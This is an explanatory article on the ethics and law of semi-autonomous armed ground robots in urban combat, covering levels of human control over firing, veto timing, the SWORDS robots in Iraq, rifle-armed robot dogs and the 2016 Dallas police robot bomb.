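# Semi-autonomous ground robots in urban combat and the ethics of supervised force

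## What the robots are, and who decides to fire at each level of autonomy

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a wheeled, tracked or legged machine with nobody aboard. Armies use ground robots to scout, haul supplies, bring back the wounded, lay and clear mines and, less often, to shoot or carry explosives up to a target. Police forces also use them, mostly to deal with suspected bombs. Armed ground robots date back at least to the First World War, when the French army deployed a remote-controlled vehicle called the Schneider Crocodile, according to Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*. The war in Ukraine has made ground robots common, though most of them carry supplies. The Ukrainian maker Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 to the country's forces. Its co-founder Roman Tkachenko told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that only "a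 very small number" fight, but that combat missions are increasing from month to month.

A person operates or supervises nearly all of these robots over a control link. Supervised force is force that a machine applies while a person keeps the authority to order it, approve it or stop it. Most of the ethical argument about armed ground robots is about which of these three powers the person really has, and whether that person can see enough in time to use it.

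### The parts of a ground robot

A typical ground robot in Ukraine resembles a flatbed trolley on caterpillar tracks. Builders stay with tracks and wheels because they are simple and cheap and spare parts are easy to get, according to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. But infantry can climb, jump or wade past obstacles that stop these robots. Most Russian models also have no armour, to save weight, which makes them easy targets for small attack drones.

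The operator sees only what the cameras show. According to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*, internal Russian military documents list good daytime cameras among the robots' strengths but confirm that the thermal cameras are poor. Indoors and at night, a poor thermal image may show that somebody is there but not who it is.

The control link carries pictures back to the operator and commands out to the robot. The simplest link is radio, which enemy jamming, weather or a hill can break. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range and shrapnel can cut it. Ukrainian units increasingly use Starlink satellite terminals, which hold a connection for far longer than ordinary radio, though the researcher Robert Tollast told Noone that the system is "not impervious" to jamming.

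The operator station at the other end has a screen, driving controls and, for an armed robot, weapon controls, and it can be far from the robot. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) observed Ukrainian units evacuating casualties with robots that waited two to five kilometres behind the forward positions while their drivers sat in the brigade's rear. Watling judged that a driver can tolerate a two-second video delay at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the robot travels seven or eight metres before the driver sees where it was. That distance hardly matters on a farm track, but it is the length of a whole staircase.

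The last part is the payload. A gun usually sits in a remote weapon station, a powered mount that turns the weapon and its sight on command. Tencore's partner companies fit these mounts to its general-purpose vehicles, and Ukrainian troops sometimes add their own, so a workshop can turn a supply vehicle into an armed one. The payload can also be an explosive charge, which makes the vehicle itself the munition, so driving it amounts to aiming and detonating it amounts to firing.

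### Why cities are hard

In urban combat, about 90 percent of targets are 50 metres or less from the soldier who identifies them, and engagements usually occur at 35 metres or less, according to *Employment and Effects of Weapons*, a chapter of the US Army's 2002 manual on urban combat. Enemies appear only briefly. Smoke, dust, shadow and unlit inner rooms make even close targets hard to see, and rubble often blocks fire along the ground, where a small robot carries its gun. Rifle bullets go through plaster and thin panelling, and a medium machine gun easily penetrates partitions, floors and furniture, so an operator who correctly identifies a gunman can still kill a civilian hidden from view in the next room.

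Buildings also get between the robot and its operator. The same manual, *FM 3-06.11*, states that man-made structures can seriously degrade line-of-sight radio. Military signals have to compete for a crowded spectrum as well. *ATP 3-06/MCTP 12-10B*, the urban doctrine shared by the U.S. Army and Marine Corps, treats a city as terrain, population and infrastructure packed together, and notes that activity inside and between buildings can go unseen by commanders.

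Clearing urban buildings still takes soldiers, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. One Ukrainian officer estimated that in some conditions four out of five robot journeys fail because of Russian drones and rough ground.

### The law that applies to whoever fires

In armed conflict, international humanitarian law places three duties on those who plan or carry out an attack. Most states have accepted these duties in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off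 the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Nobody may attack a fighter who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness.

Armies turn these duties into rules of engagement, their own orders on when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force. Military lawyers review these rules in the US Army, according to Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Army Research Laboratory. They also describe a case in which the rules failed even though people made every decision. In 2015, American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, without establishing positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target. Human control therefore does not guarantee a lawful attack, but it matters because somebody has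 to make the judgements the law requires.

Police work under human rights law, which is stricter than the law of war. The United Nations' Basic Principles of 1990 allow officers to use force only when necessary. Broadly, officers may fire at a person only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A police officer therefore may not shoot a sleeping murder suspect, although a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy fighter. Human rights law also applies in wartime, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) notes when it warns about autonomous weapons in war and policing.

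A robot operator two streets away cannot justify force by citing danger to their own life, as an officer at the door could, so the police rule requires an imminent threat to somebody else.

### Six functions in one use of force

Between the moment when a figure enters the camera's view and the moment when the gun falls silent, a person or a machine has to perform six functions:

- find: notice that a person or object is there;
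- identify: work out what it is, and whether it is a lawful target;
- decide: settle whether to use force;
- aim: point the weapon and keep it on the target;
- fire: release the shot or set off the charge;
- stop: hold fire before the shot, or break off after it.

The list adapts a standard idea in engineering psychology. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split automation into four classes of function so that designers could decide how far to automate each: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Finding and identifying fall under the first two classes, deciding under the third, and aiming and firing under the fourth. Stopping has its own entry because on some weapons it is the only function left to a person.

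A machine can do any one of the six while a person does the others. Some ground robots already highlight enemy positions for their operators, which automates finding and some of the identifying. Small attack drones offer automated aiming through "pixel lock", in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone into it. Pilots are not keen on it, and one Ukrainian commander told Watling that it causes "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against all but a few kinds of target. A sentry gun that shoots at anything moving inside a fenced zone automates deciding and firing, with almost no identification. A weapon that locks itself whenever the control link drops automates stopping.

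The list leaves out driving, and including it causes much confusion. In November 2026, a Ukrainian unit showed a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, along a route that soldiers had already scanned with a laser (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The crew used the time to watch for mines and Russian drones. Such a robot is highly autonomous as a vehicle, but its ability to drive itself does not determine who would fire a gun mounted on it.

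### Four levels, at one door

Autonomy is a matter of degree and can vary from one function to another, and no definition of a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) observes. Four levels are enough for most purposes, and a single imagined scene can show how they differ.

A tracked robot with a camera and a machine gun has stopped on the landing of an apartment block. Soldiers in the street believe a gunman has been shooting from the flat in front of the robot. A family lives there. The door opens, and a figure stands in the dark hallway, holding something long.

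Under tele-operation, a person drives the robot, aims and fires through the control link, and the machine chooses nothing. The operator must judge from the video whether a person is holding a rifle or a broom, then decide whether to shoot. The operator has the authority to fire, within the rules of engagement, unless a commander has reserved it. Almost all ground robots at the front in Ukraine work this way today. A 2026 study of Russia's ground robots found that all those in use there were still under remote control, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20 Types of Ground Robots*. The weakness at this level is the operator's view of the scene. With a two-second delay, the operator shoots at a hallway as it was two seconds ago, and the person in it may since have dropped the object or pushed a child behind the door.

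A semi-autonomous weapon may navigate, track or aim by itself but engages only targets that a person has selected. Software draws a box around a figure, labels it "armed person" and turns the gun to follow it, but the gun doesn't fire until the operator confirms. The operator still decides whether to fire, but their work has changed from looking at a hallway to checking a label that appears before they have judged the scene themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Meaningful human control requires that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to answer for its use. Madison and colleagues include among its usual premises that pressing a button on a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not acceptable control. The operator at this level has the power, but whether they have the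 understanding depends on what the screen shows and on how far they resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement.

Supervised autonomy reverses the default from holding fire to firing. Before the robot went upstairs, a commander switched it to a mode that lets it engage armed people inside this building for the next twenty minutes. At the door, the software classifies the figure, selects it as a target and fires after a short interval unless the operator intervenes. The commander authorized fire in advance against a class of people, without ever having seen this hallway. The operator can see the hallway but can only stop the robot from firing.

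At the unsupervised level, a commander activates the robot as at the supervised level, but nobody is watching it or nobody can reach it to intervene. The robot selects a target and fires without a person judging that particular target. The only authority to fire is the order the commander gave before the robot encountered the target. The robot holds no authority itself, because the law addresses people and a robot cannot hold a duty.

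| | Find and identify | Decide | Aim and fire | Stop | Who authorises the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-operation | person, through cameras | person | person | person | operator or commander, at the time |
| Semi-autonomous | machine may suggest, person confirms | person | machine may aim and fire, on a person's command | person | operator or commander, at the time |
| Supervised autonomous | machine | machine | machine | person, if in time | commander, in advance; operator may veto |
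| Unsupervised | machine | machine | machine | machine or nobody | commander, in advance |

A robot can move from one row of the table to another without anyone choosing it. If the supervised robot on the landing loses its link behind a concrete wall, it becomes an unsupervised robot, unless its builders made it hold fire when the signal drops. Concrete walls are common in cities, so the hold-fire setting deserves as much attention as the weapon's stated level of autonomy.

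The usual argument against letting machines decide at such a door is that they cannot tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that this requires understanding the intentions behind a person's actions, which a robot could not do. That judgement was partly about the technology of the time, and software has since become far better at reading images. A harder problem is that the image of the dark hallway may not show whether someone is a civilian or a fighter. A human operator looking at the same screen could not tell either, but could decide to wait, call out in the local language or send for the neighbours.

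### Loops, and Sharkey's five levels

Public debate mostly uses fewer terms. Human Rights Watch divides robotic weapons into three groups: those with a human in the loop, which deliver force only on a human command; those with a human on the loop, who can override the robot; and those with the human out of the loop. Tele-operated and semi-autonomous weapons belong to the first group, weapons with supervised autonomy to the second, and unsupervised weapons to the third.

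These phrases are convenient but leave out a lot. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that they describe simply how people relate to automated processes, but criticises the comfort they offer. One problem is that a weapon has several loops. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of an American air-to-air missile. The pilot judges a radar track hostile and launches the missile, which then uses its own radar to find and hit the target. The human is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance. Splitting force into six functions avoids this problem, because one can name the function in question.

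The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is also unclear. Reitinger argues in *Warfare* that a sentry gun does not become a supervised weapon merely because its commander can switch it off, since once active it selects and engages targets on its own. Human Rights Watch goes further and counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision is too limited to matter. That seems right, but it needs a test for "too limited", and part of that test is how many seconds the supervisor has to intervene.

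The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, drew finer lines. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five arrangements:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them. This could be acceptable, if the human really has the time and attention to deliberate.
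3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it. Unacceptable, because of automation bias.
4. A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto. Unacceptable.
5. A program selects and attacks without human involvement. Unacceptable.

The last two levels match supervised and unsupervised autonomy. If approving a machine's nomination counts as selecting a target, then choosing from a list and approving a single candidate are both semi-autonomous, and both have a human in the loop. Yet Sharkey's line between the tolerable and the intolerable falls between them. Tele-operation does not automatically reach the top level either. Sharkey requires full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a rapid means of calling off the attack at that level, and an operator watching a delayed, dim picture of a hallway has little awareness of the area.

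Sharkey may be too severe about approval, since a careful operator with a good view and enough time can reject a bad nomination. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) are more flexible. They keep the five levels, with slight changes, but propose if-then rules that set how much human control the law should require based on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. An occupied flat would presumably require more control than an empty stretch of sea.

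### When a veto can work

A supervisor's veto is real only if it can reach the weapon before the shot. Let $T$ be the time between the machine's selection of a target and the shot. Then a veto requires

$$t_{\text{out}} + t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{return}} < T$$

The outgoing delay, $t_{\text{out}}$, runs from when the robot selects a target to when that selection appears on the operator's screen. The operator must then recognise what the picture shows and decide. The return delay, $t_{\text{return}}$, runs from the operator's command to when the weapon holds fire.

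Civilian engineers have measured the two machine delays. For *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) put sensors on a remotely driven car and its control station in Luxembourg and connected them over commercial mobile networks. Video took about 0.2 seconds to reach the screen, and a turn of the remote steering wheel took about 0.3 seconds to move the wheel in the car. These were favorable conditions, since the car was parked and nobody was jamming the link. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) reports that remote control can start to get worse when the video delay exceeds 0.2 seconds.

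In the sums below, the first column uses those values, the second uses the two-second video delay that Watling considers tolerable, and the third uses a two-second delay in each direction. The human times, one second to recognise and 1.5 seconds to decide, are invented for illustration.

| Seconds (illustrative) | Good mobile link | Slow video | Slow both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing delay | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
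| Recognition | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Decision | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Return delay | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Veto in time if the robot fires after 2 seconds? | no | no | no |
| Veto in time if it fires after 5 seconds? | yes | barely | no |

With a two-second interval, the operator cannot veto in time even on the good link, and a better link would not solve the problem, because the operator needs 2.5 seconds even without either machine delay. Provost and colleagues similarly found that the network accounted for only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds of hardware delay, while the camera and steering mechanism accounted for nearly 400. A firing circuit should respond faster than a steering column, which would help a little. The largest delays are human, and nobody should want to shorten them. An operator who must decide within half a second whether the thing in the hallway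 is a broom is reacting rather than deliberating. Sharkey objects to short vetoes because fast, automatic thinking leads people to suppress doubt and assume hostile intentions. Sharkey's example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

Urban combat makes the inequality harder to satisfy. Concrete lengthens link delays, smoke and bad light slow recognition, and commanders are tempted to shorten $T$ because targets at 35 metres appear only briefly. But $T$ is a setting that someone chooses. A soldier in that doorway may have to shoot at once or die, whereas a robot's operator survives if the robot is shot. Where no soldier or hostage is in danger, an army that can accept losing robots can make them wait ten seconds before firing, or wait for approval.

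Supervision can meet the condition and still be poor, because the operator may be looking at another screen, or may see the hallway in time and misread it. Sharkey would reject the arrangement even if the operator had plenty of time, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects, while the law presumes that a doubtful figure is a civilian. If the link fails, a robot that needs the operator's approval will not fire, but one that the operator can only veto still can.

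## SWORDS in Iraq and the rifle-carrying quadrupeds

In June 2007, the US Army sent three small robots with machine guns, called SWORDS, to Iraq. A soldier had to drive each robot, aim its gun and fire it over a control link. By every official account, the robots never fired at an enemy. Today's four-legged robots that carry rifles come with software that their makers say can find people and keep the gun aimed at them, which would leave the operator with little to do except decide whether to shoot.

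### How a soldier fired SWORDS

The SWORDS project began with a bomb-disposal unit that wanted to clear cave entrances of explosives and fighters, according to Sebasto's *Lightweight Remotely Operated Weapon Systems* (2005). Sebasto worked at Picatinny Arsenal, the Army's weapons laboratory in New Jersey. In about a month, the project produced two demonstrators based on the TALON, a tracked bomb-disposal robot already in service, one with a grenade launcher and the other with a rocket launcher. After trials with troops, the designers switched to ordinary infantry guns. The version that went to Iraq cost around $200,000 and carried an M249 light machine gun. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* puts its ammunition load at about 350 rounds.

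The robot's full name is the title of a briefing by two of its managers, Dean and Zecca's *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (2006). The chassis was 85 centimetres long and moved at about eight kilometres an hour. The gun mount turned only 30 degrees to either side, so the gunner had to turn the whole robot to shoot any wider. Planned missions included room clearing during house searches, but only on ground floors. The radio reached 400 to 800 metres with a clear line of sight but only 100 to 200 metres without one, and a robot indoors usually has none.

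The mount did not steady the gun against the robot's movement, so the engineers disabled firing on the move. After stopping the robot, the gunner searched for a target through the cameras and lined up the sight. Arming the gun took three steps, with both physical and electronic safeties, according to a *Wired* report quoted by the blogger jjwiseman (2007). The gunner could then fire single shots or bursts.

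Two other changes dealt with weak signals, which on early versions could delay an order by as much as eight seconds. The final version ignored delayed commands and warned the operator when the connection was poor. It also had a kill switch that worked beyond the robot's normal control range. A person therefore performed five of the six functions in a use of force (finding, identifying, deciding, aiming and firing). The robot played a small part in the sixth, stopping, because it could ignore outdated orders.

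Sebasto conceded that remote weapons generally leave their operators less aware of their surroundings. Dean and Zecca reported that gunners in the Army's trials had trouble aligning the sight and finding and following targets until they got more training, and that they had no way to measure the distance to a target. Radio interference sometimes cut off their video, though the testers did not consider this a safety problem.

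### Why the robots stayed behind sandbags

A story soon spread that the robots had turned on their own side. Asked about SWORDS at a robotics conference in April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, said that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) went further, reporting that the robot had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers.

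Much of this was wrong. Fahey told Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008), and he had already confirmed that no robot had fired without a command. Cynthia Black, a spokesperson for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the tale "an urban legend" but acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, so the company duplicated the wiring and doubled the solder. In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours until its motor overheated and shut down, and the robot slid backwards. This was hardly a robot out of control, since the hill had a gradient of 100 percent and the Army's own tests had cleared SWORDS for gradients of up to 40 percent.

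The date of the movement Fahey meant is still unclear. *Popular Mechanics* later clarified that he had given no timeline (opswarfare, 2008). Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that a robot's chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. That account is hard to reconcile with Black's dates, and it concerns the chassis, whereas Fahey spoke of the gun. Black represented the company that sold the robot and had a reason to date every fault before the certification. Fahey had no such reason to criticise an Army programme, so his admission that "everybody lost confidence in it", which Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, deserves more weight.

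That loss of confidence largely explains why the robots never fired. Commanders put them in fixed positions behind sandbags, where the 3rd Infantry Division used them for surveillance and guard duty. If a mobile weapon can't move, Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller complained, "why not just put it on a tripod?" Quinn also said the Army had no tactics for armed robots and could not develop any without more robots to train with. It had authorized 80 more but never found the money for them. Fahey blamed the rush to meet an urgent request from the field, which had cut short the engineering.

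Shay (2010) argued in *Pandora's Box* that SWORDS would not have been a good weapon, at least in Iraq and Afghanistan, even if its wiring had never failed. Shay, a US Army officer writing at the Naval War College, wrote that a robot's camera has a narrower and coarser view than a human eye. In a city, the operator also has to stay within a few dozen yards to keep the radio link, so they must watch for danger to themselves and watch the screen at the same time. Both problems make the operator more likely to shoot a civilian. Shay concluded that it is unethical to put civilians at risk to protect soldiers.

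Because the robot is replaceable, orders to hold fire until somebody shoots at it would address much of this argument. But holding fire would not address Shay's other objection, that counterinsurgency depends on winning over the population. A family will probably not feel protected when a foreign army searches their home with a tracked robot carrying a machine gun.

### Rifles on four legs

A quadruped can climb stairs, which solves one of the problems SWORDS had. In 2021, the American company Ghost Robotics and the gunmaker SWORD International showed a rifle mounted on the Vision 60, a robot about the size of a large dog. By 2024, the Marine Corps' special operations command had two Vision 60s with guns, as Altman and Parken reported in *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators (Updated)* (2024).

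Those guns were mounted in SENTRY, a remote weapon station made by Onyx Industries. Eric Shell, the company's head of business development, said it scans an area, detects drones, people and vehicles, locks on to them and alerts the operator, who decides whether to engage. That division of work makes SENTRY, as he describes it, a semi-autonomous weapon. Shell also said the Marines were using the robots for tunnel work and perimeter security, and that an operator could control the weapon from anywhere in the world.

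The Marines' command was much more guarded, replying that it was evaluating the robot, not fielding it, that a weapon was only one of many possible payloads, and that Onyx's comments should not be taken to describe a capability. The trial therefore establishes that the Marines had the armed robots and were assessing them, but SENTRY's ability to pick out a person in a dark tunnel remains the maker's claim. The claim about distance also needs qualifying. Shay calculated that a link through a high-orbit satellite adds about a quarter of a second each way, enough for a robot at walking pace to hit an obstacle before a distant driver can stop it. That delay would be tolerable for a robot guarding a fence but not for one exploring a tunnel.

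The US Army has tested the same robot with a different gun. It told Roaten (2023) that it was considering an infantry rifle for the Vision 60, and a year later it showed one with a rifle in a small turret, marked "Lone Wolf", at an anti-drone exercise at Fort Drum in New York. In *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested*, Trevithick (2024) could not establish how much of the targeting was automatic, though soldiers at the exercise appeared to control the gun from tablets. In September 2024, at a test range in Saudi Arabia, the robot's gun engaged, and may have hit, several static targets on the ground. The article *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) described this as an anti-drone test until the Army corrected it. The test showed that the robot can carry and fire a rifle, but not that its software can track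 a moving person or identify them.

A newer robot, the Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped (CODiAQ), has come closer to combat. It carries either a 40-millimetre grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun. Its maker, Skyborne Technologies (2025), advertises a handheld controller for a single operator and software that recognizes targets, and proposes using the robot to shoot doors open and to fire at people. In 2026, the US Department of War gave it a limited safety release, which permits operational tests and "combat evaluations" with American special operations forces and a foreign ally, according to Skyborne Technologies' *CODiAQ with Modular Weapon Payload*. The $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots and 28 weapon payloads, and the government's programme manager told HeliOps that operators would get the robots and live-fire training in October 2026. The release is evidence that officials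 consider the robot safe enough to test, but it provides little evidence about whether the target recognition works.

China's army showed its own robot dog armed with an assault rifle in May 2024, during breaching drills with infantry at an exercise in Cambodia. In response, members of the US Congress asked the Pentagon to study the threat, as Shane reported in *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (2024). By July 2026, Chinese troops were rehearsing an assault on a built-up area in which drones, robot dogs and other ground robots crossed the dangerous stretches ahead of the infantry. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Робопси та безпілотники попереду, далі* (2026), described the machines' work as reconnaissance, crossing exposed ground and supporting the attack. The article's picture of a robot dog with a rifle was AI-generated, so it is not evidence of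 what the robots in the drill carried. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), published the following month on the army's site, China Military Online, includes footage of soldiers training with robot dogs and drones.

The most ambitious Chinese claims concern a heavier quadruped, the "robot wolf". The state broadcaster's *China's 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026) presented it as a machine that works in formations and enters high-risk areas in place of people. In an interview with the Beijing news site Qianlong (千龙网's *视频丨中国机器狼又进化了！“狼窝”内部画面公开* (2026)), Ben Chi, an expert at the state arms group that exhibits the wolf, said that it has cameras in front and laser scanners on all sides, can get through rubble, narrow streets and steps, and can carry a rifle, rockets or even a small missile. The interview does not cover who aims and fires, and the wolf's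 ability to move in formation does not show this either.

### When the machine frames the target

Software like SENTRY's would help operators find a target and stay on it, which SWORDS gunners found hard. An operator who no longer has to steer a sight could use that time to work out who the person is. A detector might also notice a bystander whom a tired gunner would miss. These advantages could protect civilians as well as soldiers.

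The trouble is that "person" is not a legal category of target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an apartment block holds 38 residents and two gunmen, and that the software detects all 40. It has made no mistakes, yet 38 of its 40 alerts concern somebody whom nobody may attack. If the operator wrongly approves one resident in 50, the expected number of wrongful decisions to fire is

$$38 \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.76$$

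for that one building. A gunner with the same error rate who searched by eye and came across only ten of the residents would make 0.2. The better detector has produced more wrongful shots because it has put the question "shoot or not?" to the operator more often. To come out even, the operator would have to be nearly four times as accurate.

A SWORDS gunner had to search the room before picking anyone out, then watch that person for a while to aim. An automatic tracker removes both steps, and if the sight has zoomed in, the operator may not be able to see the rest of the room. The operator could spend the time saved on aiming judging the target, but a commander could just as easily use it to have them shoot sooner. Which happens depends on the orders and the design of the screen.

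### The makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robot makers promised in an open letter not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed the letter, signed by Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. The companies also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical features that could reduce the risk. Ghost Robotics, whose Vision 60 carried the guns in both the Marine and the Army trials, did not sign.

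The pledge was narrow. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, was worried about individuals who bolted weapons to robots they had bought, and the signers said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They set up no inspections or penalties, and admitted that their commitment alone would not be enough.

The letter has not kept every signer's robots unarmed. An armed version of Unitree's AS2-W, a quadruped with wheels on its legs, appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia in the summer of 2026, weeks before the model's public unveiling, according to *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026). If Unitree armed the robot or helped someone else do it, the company broke its promise. If an army fitted the weapon without Unitree's help, the company may have kept its main promise, but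 its review of customers failed to prevent the kind of weaponization the letter was meant to stop. An ordinary retail purchase is a less likely explanation, since an army had the robot before the public did.

General-purpose and military robots were never clearly distinct. Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had helped to fund, as Martina reported in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (2026). The US Marines have tested an anti-tank rocket launcher on a commercial-grade robot dog.

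## The Dallas police robot of 2016 and San Francisco's rules

On 8 July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, fixed explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it down a college hallway and killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. It was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. In 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted to let police use robots to kill in an emergency, but a week later it voted to forbid such use.

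### The night of 7 July

Micah Johnson stepped out of a parked car and opened fire on police officers shortly before 9 p.m., at the end of a march against police killings of Black men. He was a 25-year-old Army veteran with a rifle, a handgun and body armour. He killed five officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians, according to Police1's *Timeline* of the attack. He shot one of the five from a second-floor window of El Centro College. Officers followed a trail of blood through the building and cornered him in a hallway.

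The negotiator, Larry Gordon, talked to Johnson from about nine metres away, with plasterboard between them. Gordon recalls in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* that they talked for four hours, but the police chief, David Brown, told CNN's *State of the Union* (2016) that the talks lasted about two. Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had killed and claimed, falsely, to have planted bombs. He and the police exchanged more than 200 rounds during the standoff.

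Thompson (2020), in *Standoff*, traces the idea of a robot bomb to Jeremy Borchardt, an officer on the department's SWAT team who specialized in blasting open doors. The team had already considered the alternatives. Many officers had arrived without gas masks, and tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting. Unlike a bomb, a heavy rifle fired through the wall needed precise aim, and nobody knew Johnson's position well enough. The team also wasn't certain that all the students and teachers had left. One robot could hold a shotgun, but it was so slow that Johnson might well have disabled it before it fired.

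Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, refused at first. The team normally used grams of explosive, and Borchardt wanted a pound. In a closed hallway, the blast wave would bounce off the walls and could injure the officers, but if they pulled back far enough to be safe, Johnson might escape. Borchardt answered that the department's orders let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified. He argued that if an officer who lost his pistol in a gunfight could pick up a rock, the team could use a bomb. Hertel then agreed, told the team to start building it and had them phone an explosives expert.

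Before leaving for a press conference, Brown had asked for a plan to end the standoff. When he returned, the team presented one that had taken about 15 minutes to put together, and he approved it. He asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, which he called "the extent of my guidance" in DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*. Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway, and at about 1:28 a.m. its charge of roughly a pound of C-4 plastic explosive killed Johnson.

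This was tele-operation in its simplest form, because officers made every decision. They had identified Johnson by his voice and gunfire, so a poor camera picture was very unlikely to lead them to the wrong man. A clear picture mattered more for deciding whether to stop, because officers could call off the explosion until the last moment but would have had reason to do so only if they could tell that Johnson had put down his rifle.

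The official record contains little detail. City of Dallas' *Administrative (Police) Reports* (2016), a memo to councillors six weeks after the attack, states that police "used an explosive device to end the suspect's aggression" and doesn't mention a robot. A year after the attack, the authorities had not published an account of the night, according to CBS News' *Timeline of July 7 Dallas Police Ambush*. On 31 January 2018, prosecutors announced that a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, had declined to charge the officers. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the authorities were withholding the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiation. Brown had promised on CNN to release the recorded conversation once his staff had transcribed it.

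The grand jury's decision is weak evidence on whether the killing was right. Dallas prosecutors take every police shooting to a grand jury, and the district attorney stated only that the jury "returned a no bill", meaning no charges, according to the Dallas Observer's *Dallas County Closes July 7 Investigation Into Cop Killer Micah Johnson's Death*. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from Brown, Borchardt and Gordon, who all took part and thought the bomb was justified.

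### The constitutional test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court counts killing a suspect as a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Court considered an officer who had shot an unarmed teenager running from a burglary. It ruled that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others, and that they should give a warning where feasible. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court told judges to ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done. Judges must weigh how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat and whether he was resisting or fleeing, and they must allow for the split-second decisions officers have to make.

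Johnson's crimes were extremely serious, and he was resisting with a rifle. But Verdict (2016), a legal commentary site, noted that even clear guilt does not entitle police to kill a suspect. The justification for killing Johnson therefore depends on the immediate threat he posed. Brown feared that Johnson would charge at any second and "take out many more". That gave an officer in the hallway good reason to fire as soon as Johnson appeared, but it is a weaker reason to excuse haste in Brown's own decision, since he had time to give a press conference between asking for a plan and approving it.

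Police could have warned Johnson, since the two sides were talking. Gordon's account makes it unlikely that they did, because he was asking Johnson open-ended questions to gain time while his colleagues moved the robot into position. A court might well have excused the lack of a warning, because a warning would have let Johnson shoot at the robot or run from it.

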